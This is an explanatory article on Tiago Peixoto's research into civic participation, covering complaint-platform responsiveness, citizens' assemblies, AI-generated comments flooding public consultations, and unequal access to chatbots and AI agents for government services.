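# Tiago Peixoto on how AI could strengthen or erode civic participation

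## Peixoto's earlier work on technology and participation

Tiago C. Peixoto is an international civil servant and researcher who studies citizen participation, meaning the ways people outside government report problems to it, advise it or share in its decisions. He has been a senior public sector specialist at the World Bank. He has also worked with the European Commission, the OECD and the Brazilian House of Representatives, according to a profile by CitizenLab, which makes participation software. He is a visiting professor at the University of Southampton and writes the blog Democracy Spot.

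Much of Peixoto's research concerns civic technology, meaning digital tools meant to help citizens report problems, take part in decisions or hold government to account. Examples include petition platforms and websites for reporting potholes. His work on AI came later. In 2019 he and the technologist Tom Steinberg wrote a World Bank report on emerging technologies and citizen engagement, and in *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) he proposed using AI to help citizens jointly pressure governments that ignore them.

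Some terms recur throughout this work. Responsiveness is how much a government changes what it does because of what citizens say; a reply alone does not count. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before reaching a judgment. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents picked by lot to learn about an issue, deliberate on it and make recommendations. Coordination costs are the time, money and information people need to act together.

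A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person, such as filling in and submitting a form. Synthetic participation means comments, letters or votes that software produces and someone presents as coming from citizens. Peixoto's views on all three draw heavily on what he had learned from older and much simpler software.

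### Whether governments act on what they hear

Early research on civic technology mostly counted users. In *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (2016), Peixoto and Jonathan Fox, a scholar at American University, studied how officials responded to what users said. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) They reviewed 23 platforms that let people complain about public services, rate them or press for changes. Nearly all were in the global South. They excluded platforms without enough evidence to judge the official response, and they do not present the sample as representative.

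Their measure was the share of citizens' inputs that led to an identifiable action by the government or service provider. Below 20% they scored a platform low, from 20% to 50% medium, and from 50% upwards high. Where no such share existed, they compared conditions before and after the project with what the project had set out to do. Seven platforms scored high:

| Platform | Place | Led by | Evidence of action |
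|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive listening (electricity) | Dominican Republic | Government | Corruption reports down 70% |
| MajiVoice (water) | Kenya | Government | More complaints solved, in half the time |
| Rio 1746 | Rio de Janeiro | Government | 99% of complaints reported solved |
| Digital participatory budgeting | Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil | Government | All priority projects entered in the budget |
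| Lungisa | Cape Town | Civil society group | 98% of complaints reported solved |
| I Change My City | India | Civil society group | 51% of complaints resolved |
| Por Mi Barrio | Montevideo | Civil society group | 50% of complaints resolved |

These scores deserve some caution because several rely on figures from the platforms' own websites or staff, and the last two barely meet the threshold. In the participatory budgeting case, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, a project counted as a success once it was in the budget, but the state carried out only some of these projects.

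Of the other sixteen, four scored medium and twelve low, including Kenya's Huduma, where none of the 3,000 reports that users sent by text message, email and Twitter was resolved. Even among the eight platforms that drew more than 100,000 inputs each, only three scored high on responsiveness. UNICEF's U-Report, which polls young Ugandans by text message and passes the results to members of parliament, had more than 299,000 registered users, but evaluators found no systematic evidence that it affected policy or how members of parliament did their jobs.

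Government involvement is the factor that stands out in the seven successful cases, since government either led the platform or was a partner in all of them. Partnership did not guarantee success, though. I Paid a Bribe in India and Check My School in the Philippines both had official partners and got little done. Peixoto and Fox also suggest that publishing complaints helps, because five of the seven did so. But the less successful platforms published them at least as often (13 of 16), and Peixoto and Fox report no pattern elsewhere in the same paper.

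They distinguish a government's capacity to respond from its willingness. MajiVoice adds capacity by attaching each complaint to a work order that managers can follow until someone closes it. Kenyan water providers also had a reason to respond, because their contract renewals depended on performance and a regulator could take legal action against the worst performers. Although MajiVoice is celebrated as a digital platform, fewer than 3% of its complaints arrived by text message or online. Three quarters of the people who complained did so in person, so the technology was useful mostly for handling complaints within the office.

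Peixoto and Fox found that, with a few exceptions, the platforms had not yet affected officials' willingness to respond. Feedback technology helps managers who want to fix problems find out what is broken. "This matters when policymakers already care," they write. This suggests a less flattering reading of the main finding, because a government that builds a complaints system, or agrees to partner with one, has probably already decided to answer some complaints. The 23 cases are too few to separate the effect of official involvement from the effect of the goodwill that led to it.

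Where the goodwill is missing, they hope for change through collective action, but there too the software did little by itself. Petitions on Change.org were considerably more likely to succeed when an organisation sponsored them. On Pressure Pan, a Brazilian campaigning site, campaigns were three times as likely to succeed when the site's staff helped mobilise supporters.

### What a response does to the next complaint

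An unanswered complaint may also put people off sending another. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017) tested this in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, using data from FixMyStreet, a British website where residents mark problems such as potholes and dead streetlights on a map. The site forwards each report to the local council. The charity mySociety, which launched the site in 2007, gave them its records of 399,364 reports from 154,957 people.

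They start from a formula that political scientists use for voting:

R = P × B − C

R is the reward for taking part, P the probability that taking part changes anything, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost in time and effort. The formula is notoriously bad at predicting turnout. A single vote almost never decides an election, so P is close to zero and the formula predicts that nobody will vote. It fits pothole reports better, because a report takes a few minutes and the person who sent it can check the road afterward. If the council has filled the hole, that person's estimate of P should rise, and so should the chance that they send another report.

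Among people whose first problem was marked as fixed, 24.1% sent another report, against 13.6% of the rest. This simple comparison seems to support the idea, but about 80% of the "fixed" marks came from the people who had sent the reports, and people who return to a website to update a report are already inclined to use it again. The researchers therefore excluded every first report that its own sender had marked as fixed. They compared people whose problem had been marked as fixed by a council or another user within 35 days with people whose problem had no such mark, and counted only reports sent after day 35 and within a year of the first. They also adjusted for the council, the date, the type of problem and whether the first report included a photo, which is a rough sign of the sender's keenness.

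On this stricter comparison, an estimated 11.6% of users would report again without a fix and 18.2% with one, a gap of 6.6 percentage points, or a relative increase of 57%. The effect is sizeable, though more than four in five people who got a fix sent no further reports in that period. The researchers describe the effect on the total number of reports a person eventually sent as small.

Sjoberg and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect. Nobody checked the streets, so a problem counts as "fixed" if someone said it was. People who write clear, reasonable reports may get better service and also be more likely to write again, and a photo captures only part of that. Dipoppa and Grossman (2020) also studied reports of street problems in England, in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*. They consider responsiveness likely to be endogenous,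 meaning related to other causes of participation, and used the timing of local elections to address this. The FixMyStreet data also cover only people who had already reported something once.

U-Report fits the theory poorly, since its membership kept growing while parliament almost entirely ignored it. Perhaps answering a text-message poll takes so little effort that people will do it even if almost nothing comes of it. Either way, Peixoto and Fox had reason to warn against treating heavy use of a platform as proof that a government is responsive.

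### Who turns up

On 26 March 2009, President Barack Obama held an online town hall on the economy. Anyone could submit a question through the White House website and vote on other people's. Internet News' *Obama Hosts Online Town Hall Meeting* reported a final count of 92,922 people, 104,074 questions and more than 3.6 million votes. In the budget category, seven of the ten most popular questions were about legalising marijuana. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the five most popular questions under "financial stability" were also about it.

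Observers credited a campaign by NORML, an organisation that lobbies for marijuana legalisation. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Paolo Spada, a researcher at the University of Southampton, and Peixoto do not object to the cause, but doubt that it was Americans' main budgetary worry in an economic downturn. Although 92,000 people took part, they had chosen themselves, and a well-organised minority could set the agenda. *The President's Never-Ending Virtual Town Hall*, in The Nation, counted six people whose online questions reached the president.

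In *The haves and the have-nots*, Peixoto, Mellon and Sjoberg followed four civic technology projects from who participated to what policies resulted. They found that unrepresentative participation does not always lead to skewed outcomes. On Change.org, women started fewer petitions than men, but theirs were more likely to succeed. In Rio Grande do Sul, online voters differed from offline voters, but the types of project that won funding stayed the same because the rules of the process favoured redistribution. Who benefits depends partly on who participates and partly on how the rules turn their input into decisions.

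Citizens' assemblies are the usual remedy for self-selection, and Peixoto once recommended them in the usual terms. Random selection, he told CitizenLab, gives you a "microcosm" of the population. By 2023 he had become a good deal more careful. Peixoto and Spada (2023), in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, make the case against the microcosm with some arithmetic. Suppose that an assembly should reflect ethnicity, age, income, location and gender, including the ways in which they combine, so that it has a place for, say, a young woman on a low income from a particular ethnic group and district. Let the first four traits have five equally large groups each, and gender two. The number of combinations is

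5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250

and the assembly needs at least that many members to seat one person of each kind. Most assemblies have about 70 members or fewer, so they can cover at most 70 of the 1,250 combinations, or under 6%. Equal groups are a generous assumption, too. If one ethnic minority makes up a tenth of the population, organisers must draw about ten people to expect one member of it. The multiplier for ethnicity then rises from 5 to 10 and the minimum to 5³ × 10 × 2 = 2,500. Even this buys only one person per combination, who can hardly speak for everyone of that description.

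Kyle Redman, who designs and runs such assemblies, replied in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with Spada and Peixoto. He argues that assemblies are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". He points out that a random sample can reflect a population's views without including one of every kind of person, and that the required size barely grows once a population passes 20,000. It is up to each political community to decide how closely an assembly must resemble the public in finer detail.

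He is right about the 1,250, and the figure rules out the idea that 70 people can mirror a society in all its combinations. Most organisers don't need to claim that much, but even a weaker claim has problems. The median assembly in the OECD's database has 40 members. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of the population favours a policy, a random sample of that size could easily have anywhere from 45% to 75% in favour before discussion begins.

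Redman's remedy for small samples is to require 80% support within the assembly for any recommendation, so that even a large sampling error should leave a majority of the public on the same side. Spada and Peixoto reply that assembly members, unlike poll respondents, are there to change their minds, and that who is in the room affects how they do so. If the sample misses the people who would have made the best case for option B, the group may settle on option A almost unanimously, and option A will pass the 80% threshold. They add that such a high threshold favours proposals that upset nobody.

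In the OECD's data, which lack a figure for about half of the cases, the median share of invited people who agree to take part is 4%. Organisers can balance these volunteers by age or income, but less easily by how much they like meetings or whether they think the exercise is worth a weekend. Redman shares the concern and wants to pay people properly; one proposal in Australia offered A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. The public may be less willing than he is to accept an assembly that is only "broadly" representative. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann found that involving an assembly made a decision process seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership removed a substantial part of the gain.

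Spada and Peixoto would still keep the lottery, but for a different reason, which is that it is a fair way of keeping people out. NORML could send its supporters to a website, but it could not make a lottery pick them. In an invented example where one person in a thousand belongs to a campaign, a purely random assembly of 70 would most likely include no campaigners. If every campaigner accepted the invitation but only 4% of everyone else did, campaigners would make up about 2.4% of the volunteers and get one or two of the 70 seats. Low acceptance weakens the protection, but that is still a much smaller share than seven of the top ten questions.

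They would also use the lottery for narrower purposes. After a planning process in Vancouver failed to attract renters, organisers of a 2014 assembly in the Grandview-Woodland neighbourhood recruited with that gap in mind. Spada and Peixoto expect selection by lot to remain justified as technology improves, because even if software could host a discussion among millions of people, an organised group could still flood a forum open to everyone.

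## AI in public consultations: sorting real input and adding false voices

NORML needed real supporters to take over a White House question page in 2009, but software that writes like a person could do much the same without them. Peixoto has warned of this, though in 2019 he also predicted that bots would help citizens organise.

### Predictions from 2019

In October 2019 the World Bank published *Citizen Engagement*, in which Peixoto and Steinberg, founder of mySociety, the charity behind FixMyStreet, made 11 predictions about technology and politics and proposed six measures for governments. They had interviewed about thirty people and hoped to alert officials to changes they might not have noticed. They wrote in *11 predictions about tech and citizen engagement* that they expected to be "laughably wrong on some fronts".

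Three of the predictions bear on consultations. The first was that people would be able to prove their identity online with biometric passports, bank cards or social media accounts, making it quick to sign a petition or vote on a proposal, and that officials would then have to respond more. Liliya Zemnukhova (2020), who summarised the predictions for Russian readers, suspected that officials would not become more open. Many people share her doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (OECD, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021. The survey measures what people expect of officials, who may be more responsive than people think.

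The second prediction was that automation would make citizens' reports easier to collect and quicker to act on. Governments have begun doing this, mostly in small trials. According to CitizenLab's summary, the 2019 report also raised a concern that if data reveal a broken streetlight before anyone complains, people may lose the habit of contacting government, and with it the wish to take part in more demanding ways. The link between repairs and repeat reports on FixMyStreet makes this plausible, since people who never need to report a problem don't learn that reporting works.

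The third concerned bots, which Peixoto and Steinberg thought could recruit activists and coordinate their work. Peixoto then wrote about bots mainly as posing as people, until he returned to the earlier hope in *The Algorithmic Hand*.

### The gloomy scenario

In *Underestimated effects of AI on democracy, and a gloomy scenario*, posted on Democracy Spot in August 2023, Peixoto describes a scenario in which bots flood a public consultation and policymakers give their messages the same weight as messages from people. Governments then set up their own bots to reply, and humans are "left out of the conversation entirely". The post is only four paragraphs long and leaves some steps of the scenario unexplained.

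One is the effort of writing. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, explain in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, that politicians have long treated mail as a sign of how much people care about an issue, because a letter takes effort. A language model removes most of that effort, which makes a letter a much weaker sign of how strongly its sender feels. In the formula R = P × B − C, the cost C has dropped for everybody. That helps people who find official letters hard to write, but also anyone who wants to send them in huge numbers.

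Peixoto then argues that officials cannot tell AI-written messages from those people write, relying on an experiment that Kreps and Kriner ran in 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Students wrote letters taking a left-wing or a right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave GPT-3 twelve of these letters, one for each side of each issue, and had it write 100 new letters based on each, as Blackwood (2023) describes in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators, four or five each.

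Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant difference. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. GPT-3's rate was higher on education, though not by a statistically significant margin, and about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Peixoto's post refers to members of Congress, but everyone in the experiment was a state legislator. Some told the researchers that they recognise fakes by the lack of local detail or, because their districts are so small, by an unfamiliar name. National politicians would find these methods harder to use. Other signs were GPT-3's mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner correctly expected such mistakes to become rarer as models improved.

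The experiment is weaker evidence of influence. More than four in five of the students' emails also went unanswered. If an office sends everyone the same form letter, its reply doesn't show that it mistook a machine's email for a person's. Kreps and Kriner counted replies but not votes or amendments, so they didn't measure changes in policy. They also didn't test the effect of a flood of messages, since five emails wouldn't strain an office's inbox.

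In 2017, before GPT-3 existed, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on a proposal to change its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. By Kreps and Kriner's account, a campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of these, and a college student in favour of it sent another 7 million with a script, which together made up over two thirds of the total. The fraud was easy to detect because so many of the comments were copies. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. With a current language model, the student could have made all 7 million comments different.

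Researchers were already testing AI tools for answering constituents when Peixoto wrote about governments replying with bots. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), a team that included Kreps, had 120 people play legislative staff and answer constituents' emails with a language model that suggested either sentences or whole messages. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran two further experiments on such replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* presents their result as good news because a handful of staff cannot keep up with the mail, and more personal, responsive answers written with AI increased constituents' trust.

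That is a fair point in favour of the bots, at least for offices that now answer nobody. It is also slightly alarming, because better letters could lead people to trust a legislator more and complain less even though the legislator's decisions haven't changed.

In Peixoto's scenario, people do not choose to leave; the machines carry on without them. Whether people would then stop writing is a separate question. Someone who learns that only software reads the mail should lower their estimate of P, the chance that writing changes anything. But with C close to zero they might write anyway, much as U-Report's members kept answering polls that parliament ignored. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) examines the related question of how people's political attitudes and behaviour change once they know that AI may have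 drafted the letters.

### Washington's response

Peixoto's post mentions an official response from the White House. President Joe Biden's executive order of 6 April 2023 required the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal regulations, only to consider "guidance or tools" for three problems in the comment process: mass comments, computer-generated comments, and comments sent in the name of someone who never agreed to them. Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 14094 (Joe Biden, 2023)* reproduces the wording.

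In *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, OIRA's administrator, Revesz (2024), reported that by November 2024 the office had helped provide agencies with software that groups repetitive comments. It had also set up a working group in which dozens of officials from many agencies shared advice. He also reported that the official comment website, Regulations.gov, was using reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, and that OIRA was working on further checks.

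Two months later, on 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Judging by the text, the issue of public comments had little to do with the revocation, as the list runs from climate policy to offshore drilling. He also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it where appropriate.

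Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives after a 2024 version lapsed. The act would require agencies to check, as far as possible, whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish a single copy with the number of people who sent it. A House committee approved an amended text by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

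As introduced, the bill defines a comment as "computer-generated" if software produced most of its substance, but the check at the point of submission concerns who sent it. A pensioner who asks a chatbot to write to the Environmental Protection Agency and then submits the comment herself would pass the check, even though the comment is computer-generated. Higgins would leave each agency to set its own policy on such comments, within guidance from the White House budget office. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report within two years on how common they are, though ideally that report would have come first.

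### Software that sorts real comments

Even without fakes, officials often ask for more comments than they can read. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries in which AI supported citizen participation, and sorted the tools into nine types. One type groups many written contributions by theme and picks out unusual ones. Others translate, transcribe speech, answer questions about how to take part, or filter out spam and organised fakery. In England, Swindon Borough Council built a tool called Simply Readable that rewrites technical documents in Easy Read, a format for people with learning disabilities. The tool fits one of the six measures Peixoto and Steinberg proposed in 2019, designing civic technology for more than the standard user.

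The evidence is thin so far. Of the 50 cases the OECD collected, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, and most were local. Its staff gathered the cases through desk research and say the findings do not generalise. Desk research is also more likely to find projects that people were pleased with, because those are more likely to be written up.

Grouping software reduced the 300,000 comments that a US federal agency had received on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones, Revesz reports. If an official needs two minutes per comment, that cuts the reading from 10,000 hours to 1,000, or from about five years of one person's working time to six months. Officials do not have to skim, and they are less likely to miss a detailed letter from someone who knows the industry among 400 copies of a template. The software may do no more than make the reading easier. Revesz does not say whether any of the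 comments changed the rule, and he names neither the agency nor the regulation.

The tool also depends on people copying one another. If a campaign gave each of its 270,000 supporters a differently worded letter, the tool would still leave 300,000 comments to read. Software that groups comments by meaning could reduce that number, but it might lose details particular to individual comments. The OECD warns that AI summaries may reduce a debate to "central options" and lose minority views, and that officials may accept the output without checking it.

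The OECD agrees with what Peixoto and Fox found about complaint platforms. It attributes the weak link between participation and decisions partly to a lack of political will, and says AI tools cannot repair that link. The tools give a government more capacity to listen, which is useful if it intends to listen.

The OECD also describes a way to cut citizens out without fake letters. Companies already sell simulated consumers for market research, and simulated citizens may follow. A government might then decide that it no longer has to ask real ones, which would resemble Peixoto's gloomy scenario but with one bot instead of two.

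### Checking who is speaking

The available defences stop different things:

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping duplicates | Copied letters, as in 2017 | Letters that a model words differently each time |
| reCAPTCHA and similar tests | Simple scripts | People pasting in fake letters, and AI agents able to pass the test |
| Software that detects AI text | Some machine-written letters | Machine-written letters that someone has edited |
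| Identity checks | Invented people and repeat senders | Real people sending what a campaign wrote for them |

Detection software, seemingly the most direct remedy, can wrongly flag thousands of human-written comments in a large consultation. Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of the best detectors in 2023 at close to 90%. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds of text, and 10,000 of 100,000 comments are machine-written. It will flag 9,000 of those, along with 9,000 of the 90,000 that people wrote, so half of its flags will be wrong. Even a correct flag doesn't show that a comment misrepresents what a real person thinks. Revesz notes that AI can help a newcomer draft a comment, and the OECD notes that it may help people who would otherwise censor themselves. An agency that threw out machine-written text would lose these people's comments too.

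Identity checks address the actual offence in synthetic participation, which is pretending to be someone else or many people. They would have stopped the student with the script, but they would also stop some people with every right to be heard. In his interview with CitizenLab, Peixoto said governments should ask whether everyone affected by a problem is eligible to take part, and gave children and undocumented immigrants as examples. An undocumented parent may have a lot to say about a school closure but be unwilling to show identification to the authorities. Someone reporting on their own employer's safety record may also be unwilling to identify themselves. If the check exists only online, older people and those with poor internet access could drop out as well. Peixoto's advice to combine online and offline channels applies here, though paper forms would also let people avoid the check.

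How strict an identity check should be depends on what the government does with the input. In a participatory budgeting vote, each false identity cancels a real person's choice, so a strict check is easier to defend. When an agency is looking for mistakes in a draft regulation, a valid objection is useful no matter who sends it, and requiring proof of identity mostly reduces the number of objections it receives. Personal testimony is harder to handle because a story about losing a home to a flood is evidence only if it happened, and no identity check can establish that.

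Governments can also rely less on the comments they are sent. Kreps and Kriner suggest opinion polls in each district and more town meetings. Town meetings, however, attract the angriest people. The organisers of a poll or a citizens' assembly choose whom to ask, so invented commenters cannot take part. Polls and assemblies cannot easily reveal a problem that nobody in government thought to ask about, so agencies still need a channel that anyone can write to.

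## Unequal access: language, income and personal AI agents

A channel that anyone can write to still favours people who write well and have time. AI could reduce that advantage, because a chatbot will explain a form or draft a letter for anybody. Since 2023 Peixoto has argued that AI could also create new advantages for people who speak the right language or have money or a good AI agent.

### Models that learn mostly from English

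In *The Hidden Risks of AI*, posted in August 2023, Peixoto cites research finding that ethnically diverse teams produce more influential science and that politically mixed teams of editors produce better Wikipedia articles. He expects language models to benefit similarly from diverse training text. One risk is that a model trained mostly on English text will miss part of what people know. Asked how a village should share its irrigation water, for example, it might give a textbook answer because the only account of a better local method is in Quechua. The other risk is that speakers of less common languages will get less use out of AI. Peixoto calls both risks hypothetical.

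Unequal service from AI is the first of four concerns in *AI and the Future of Government*, a March 2024 policy brief by Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan. Otaviano Canuto is an economist and former World Bank vice president, and Luke Jordan founded Grassroot, a South African technology non-profit. They call the problem a new digital divide, since a village can have cheap, fast internet and still get poor answers. They say speech recognition covers only a fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, which matters most to people who can't read. Their remedies include open-source models, opening government data to developers, and joint projects between countries with similar languages. Singapore has put $70 million into a model for Southeast Asian languages.

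Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) later measured part of the gap in *RADAR*. They had four chatbots answer everyday questions about 20 public services in each of 166 countries, and two AI models scored the answers out of 10. Answers about countries whose government websites are in English scored 0.34 points higher, after adjusting for national income, internet use, population and the quality of government. This lead is modest, at slightly under half the typical spread between countries.

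The chatbots' most common failure was giving a bad link. Answers about poor countries were nearly as detailed as answers about rich ones, but on a three-point scale for citing a working official source, rich countries averaged 2.04 and poor ones 1.04. Someone in a poor country may therefore get a fluent, confident answer with a link that doesn't work. Scores rose with the amount of web text in a country's main administrative language, such as English or French, but not with the amount in its indigenous language.

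A country whose language has few speakers can still score well. Estonia, for example, came first overall, and its published results imply a chatbot score of about 8.8, against an average of about 7.8.

All the questions were in English, however, so the scores are little help in judging what happens to someone who asks in Hausa. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the test in each country's official language. They ran the chats in December 2025 and again in March 2026, but they can't say whether the gap has narrowed because they changed the method in between and published only the second set. The test also doesn't address Peixoto's original worry about knowledge that models never learn.

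### When the rich and everyone else disagree

On income, the brief focuses on policy rather than software. Peixoto and colleagues argue that governments tend to follow the wealthy when the wealthy and everyone else want different things, and that ordinary people put up with this because the two groups usually want the same thing. They picture the two groups' preferences as overlapping circles. If AI makes incomes more unequal, the circles overlap less and ordinary people get their way less often, even if officials are no less attentive to them.

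Their leading example is *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005) by the political scientist Martin Gilens. The paper took almost 2,000 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked which changes the government later made. When people on different incomes disagreed, policy strongly followed the preferences of the affluent and had almost no relation to those of poor or middle-income Americans. The affluent group was at the 90th percentile of income, so it consisted more of comfortable professionals than of billionaires.

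The main objection comes from Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), who re-examined Gilens's later data in *When Do the Rich Win?* They found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The objection is weaker for the poor, who got their way much less often when neither of the other groups agreed with them.

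A little arithmetic shows how much the dispute matters to the brief. Suppose that whatever both groups want always happens (in practice governments leave a lot undone). The share of issues on which ordinary people get their way is then

S = a + (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of issues on which the groups agree and w is the share of disagreements that ordinary people win. If they never win, a fall in agreement from 90% to 80% takes S from 90% to 80%. If they win 47% of the time, S falls from 94.7% to 89.4%. The objection roughly halves the damage and leaves the direction unchanged.

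It is uncertain whether agreement will fall. The economists whom Peixoto and colleagues cite forecast only that AI will widen inequality if governments do nothing to prevent it. The claim that opinions move apart as incomes do also needs more support. Rich and poor already disagree about taxes and social protection, but a disagreement at one moment doesn't show that the gap in opinion grows with the gap in income.

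The brief describes a second way inequality could make government less responsive. As people get richer they expect better services, and if the state disappoints them they pay for private ones. Those who leave are often the people best placed to complain, so the service gets worse for whoever stays. The brief doubts that governments can use AI to improve services quickly enough to keep these people, because companies adopt AI faster and fewer than one in five digital government projects fully meet their goals. It prefers to involve citizens in the reforms by combining open consultations, like the one behind Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights, with citizens' assemblies. That is reasonable, but an assembly's advice still has to be adopted through the same unequal political system, a problem Peixoto returned to in *The Algorithmic Hand*.

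### A permit with and without an agent

An AI agent lets someone keep using a public service without waiting in the queue. Peixoto and Jordan discuss this in *Agents for the few, queues for the many* (2024), an essay for the Reboot Democracy blog that Peixoto republished on Democracy Spot in December 2024.

Without an AI agent, a café owner who wants to put tables on the pavement has to read the council's rules, work out which form applies, find her insurance certificate, draw a plan and send everything off. If an official emails three weeks later to ask for a missing measurement and she overlooks the message on a busy weekend, the application lapses. With an agent, she says what she wants and approves the result. The agent reads the rules, fills in the form from her files, checks the application's status every morning and answers the official within minutes. The council applies the same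 rules in both cases, but with an agent she spends less time on the application and is less likely to give up.

The agent also has to log in. Few governments have a way for software to show whom it is acting for, so it would probably use her password, as if it were her. Accountants already do much the same on tax websites. Peixoto and Jordan expect companies to build agents in this legal grey zone and charge a lot for them to cover the development costs and the risk. The customers would be people who already pay to avoid queues, such as Brazilians who hire a *despachante* to deal with officials or Britons who pay extra for a fast passport, while everyone else would keep waiting.

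They think banning agents would make this worse and propose three measures instead. An AI Opportunities Agency would look for fair uses of agents in public services, as a counterpart to the bodies that work on AI safety. An "agent power of attorney" would let people authorise an approved agent to sign for them, but only for services they name. The café owner could let her agent renew the permit but not handle her taxes. Under the third measure, approved companies would compete for users, and the state would pay them a fixed fee for each application they completed successfully and also offer its own agent.

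The fixed fee needs revising. If it is the same for every case, companies will prefer easy cases to, for example, someone with no fixed address and three part-time jobs. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate if they are paid when the government approves an application, or to send in hopeless claims if they are paid on submission.

The approved list is modelled on open banking, under which authorised companies can get a customer's permission to manage their accounts. Open banking is a good precedent for giving permission but a weaker one for dealing with mistakes, because a bank can refund a wrong payment, while a false statement on a benefit claim may get the claimant prosecuted. Peixoto and Jordan admit that slow approval could leave the public with a list of bad agents while the rich buy better ones elsewhere, and that lax approval could let in criminals who misuse people's digital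 signatures.

By 2026, Jordan and colleagues still favoured powers of attorney and registries of certified agents, possibly with subsidies, but had come to want automated reviews with clear rules so that officials couldn't delay approval at will. They had also become more cautious about what agents should have access to. They write that governments should make it easier for agents to read public pages on rules and fees, but that obstacles to logging in or paying may be there for good reason.

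### What happened to Direct File

Peixoto and Jordan want the public agent available from the start, because companies that offer agents first will try to keep the state out. Their example is Direct File, a free service for filing tax returns directly with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS launched it in 2024, after tax preparation firms had resisted the idea for years.

The IRS's Direct File lasted two filing seasons. In November 2025 the IRS told the 25 participating states that it would not be available in 2026 and had no future launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Direct File won’t happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025). Users had rated it highly, but tax preparation companies and Republicans had sought to end it. The Treasury blamed low use and high costs. IBFD's *US Treasury Ends Direct File Among States, Restoring Prior Free File Option* reports that people filed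 296,531 returns with it for 2024, at a cost of $41 million, or $138 each. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that there were "better alternatives", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*.

The low use is a bigger problem than the $138, since software costs a lot to build but little to offer to one more person. Those returns were about 0.2% of the 146 million filed that year, and a service with so few users has few people to defend it. Peixoto and Jordan were right about the opposition, but an early start is not enough to protect a public option. The payments to private agents might last longer, because the companies receiving them would lobby to keep them.

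Other governments are still trying. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, describes Estonia's Bürokratt, which connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations. A citizen can state a need and learn which services and steps apply, but the assistants do not sign for her.

### Have agents stayed with the rich?

The prediction looks weak on price so far. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked an agent whether his home was in a fair band for council tax, a British property tax. He says in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that the agent replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered to take it further. He stopped it there, but reckons a complete appeal would have cost him about 12p. This is one person's estimate for an unfinished task, and he tries agents more than most people. The low price also won't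 help people who have never heard of agents.

Figures on use are less helpful. In a 2025 survey that Jordan and colleagues cite, 21% of Australians said they had used generative AI to find information about government services. That figure covers looking up information rather than having an agent apply for services, and it isn't broken down by income.

The broadest evidence comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (August 2026), which has a co-author at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They define "flooding" as an AI-enabled surge in requests, or in their complexity, that strains the service. They considered 2,288 services in 12 countries, using AI models to search and checking the results by hand. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly help, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside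 source blamed AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

In 87% of the cases, AI made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, and people generally did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Most cases seemed to involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People fighting over a refused benefit are unlikely to be mostly rich, so AI seems to have helped some of those whom Peixoto and Jordan expected it to leave behind. It has helped them file claims, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning had improved.

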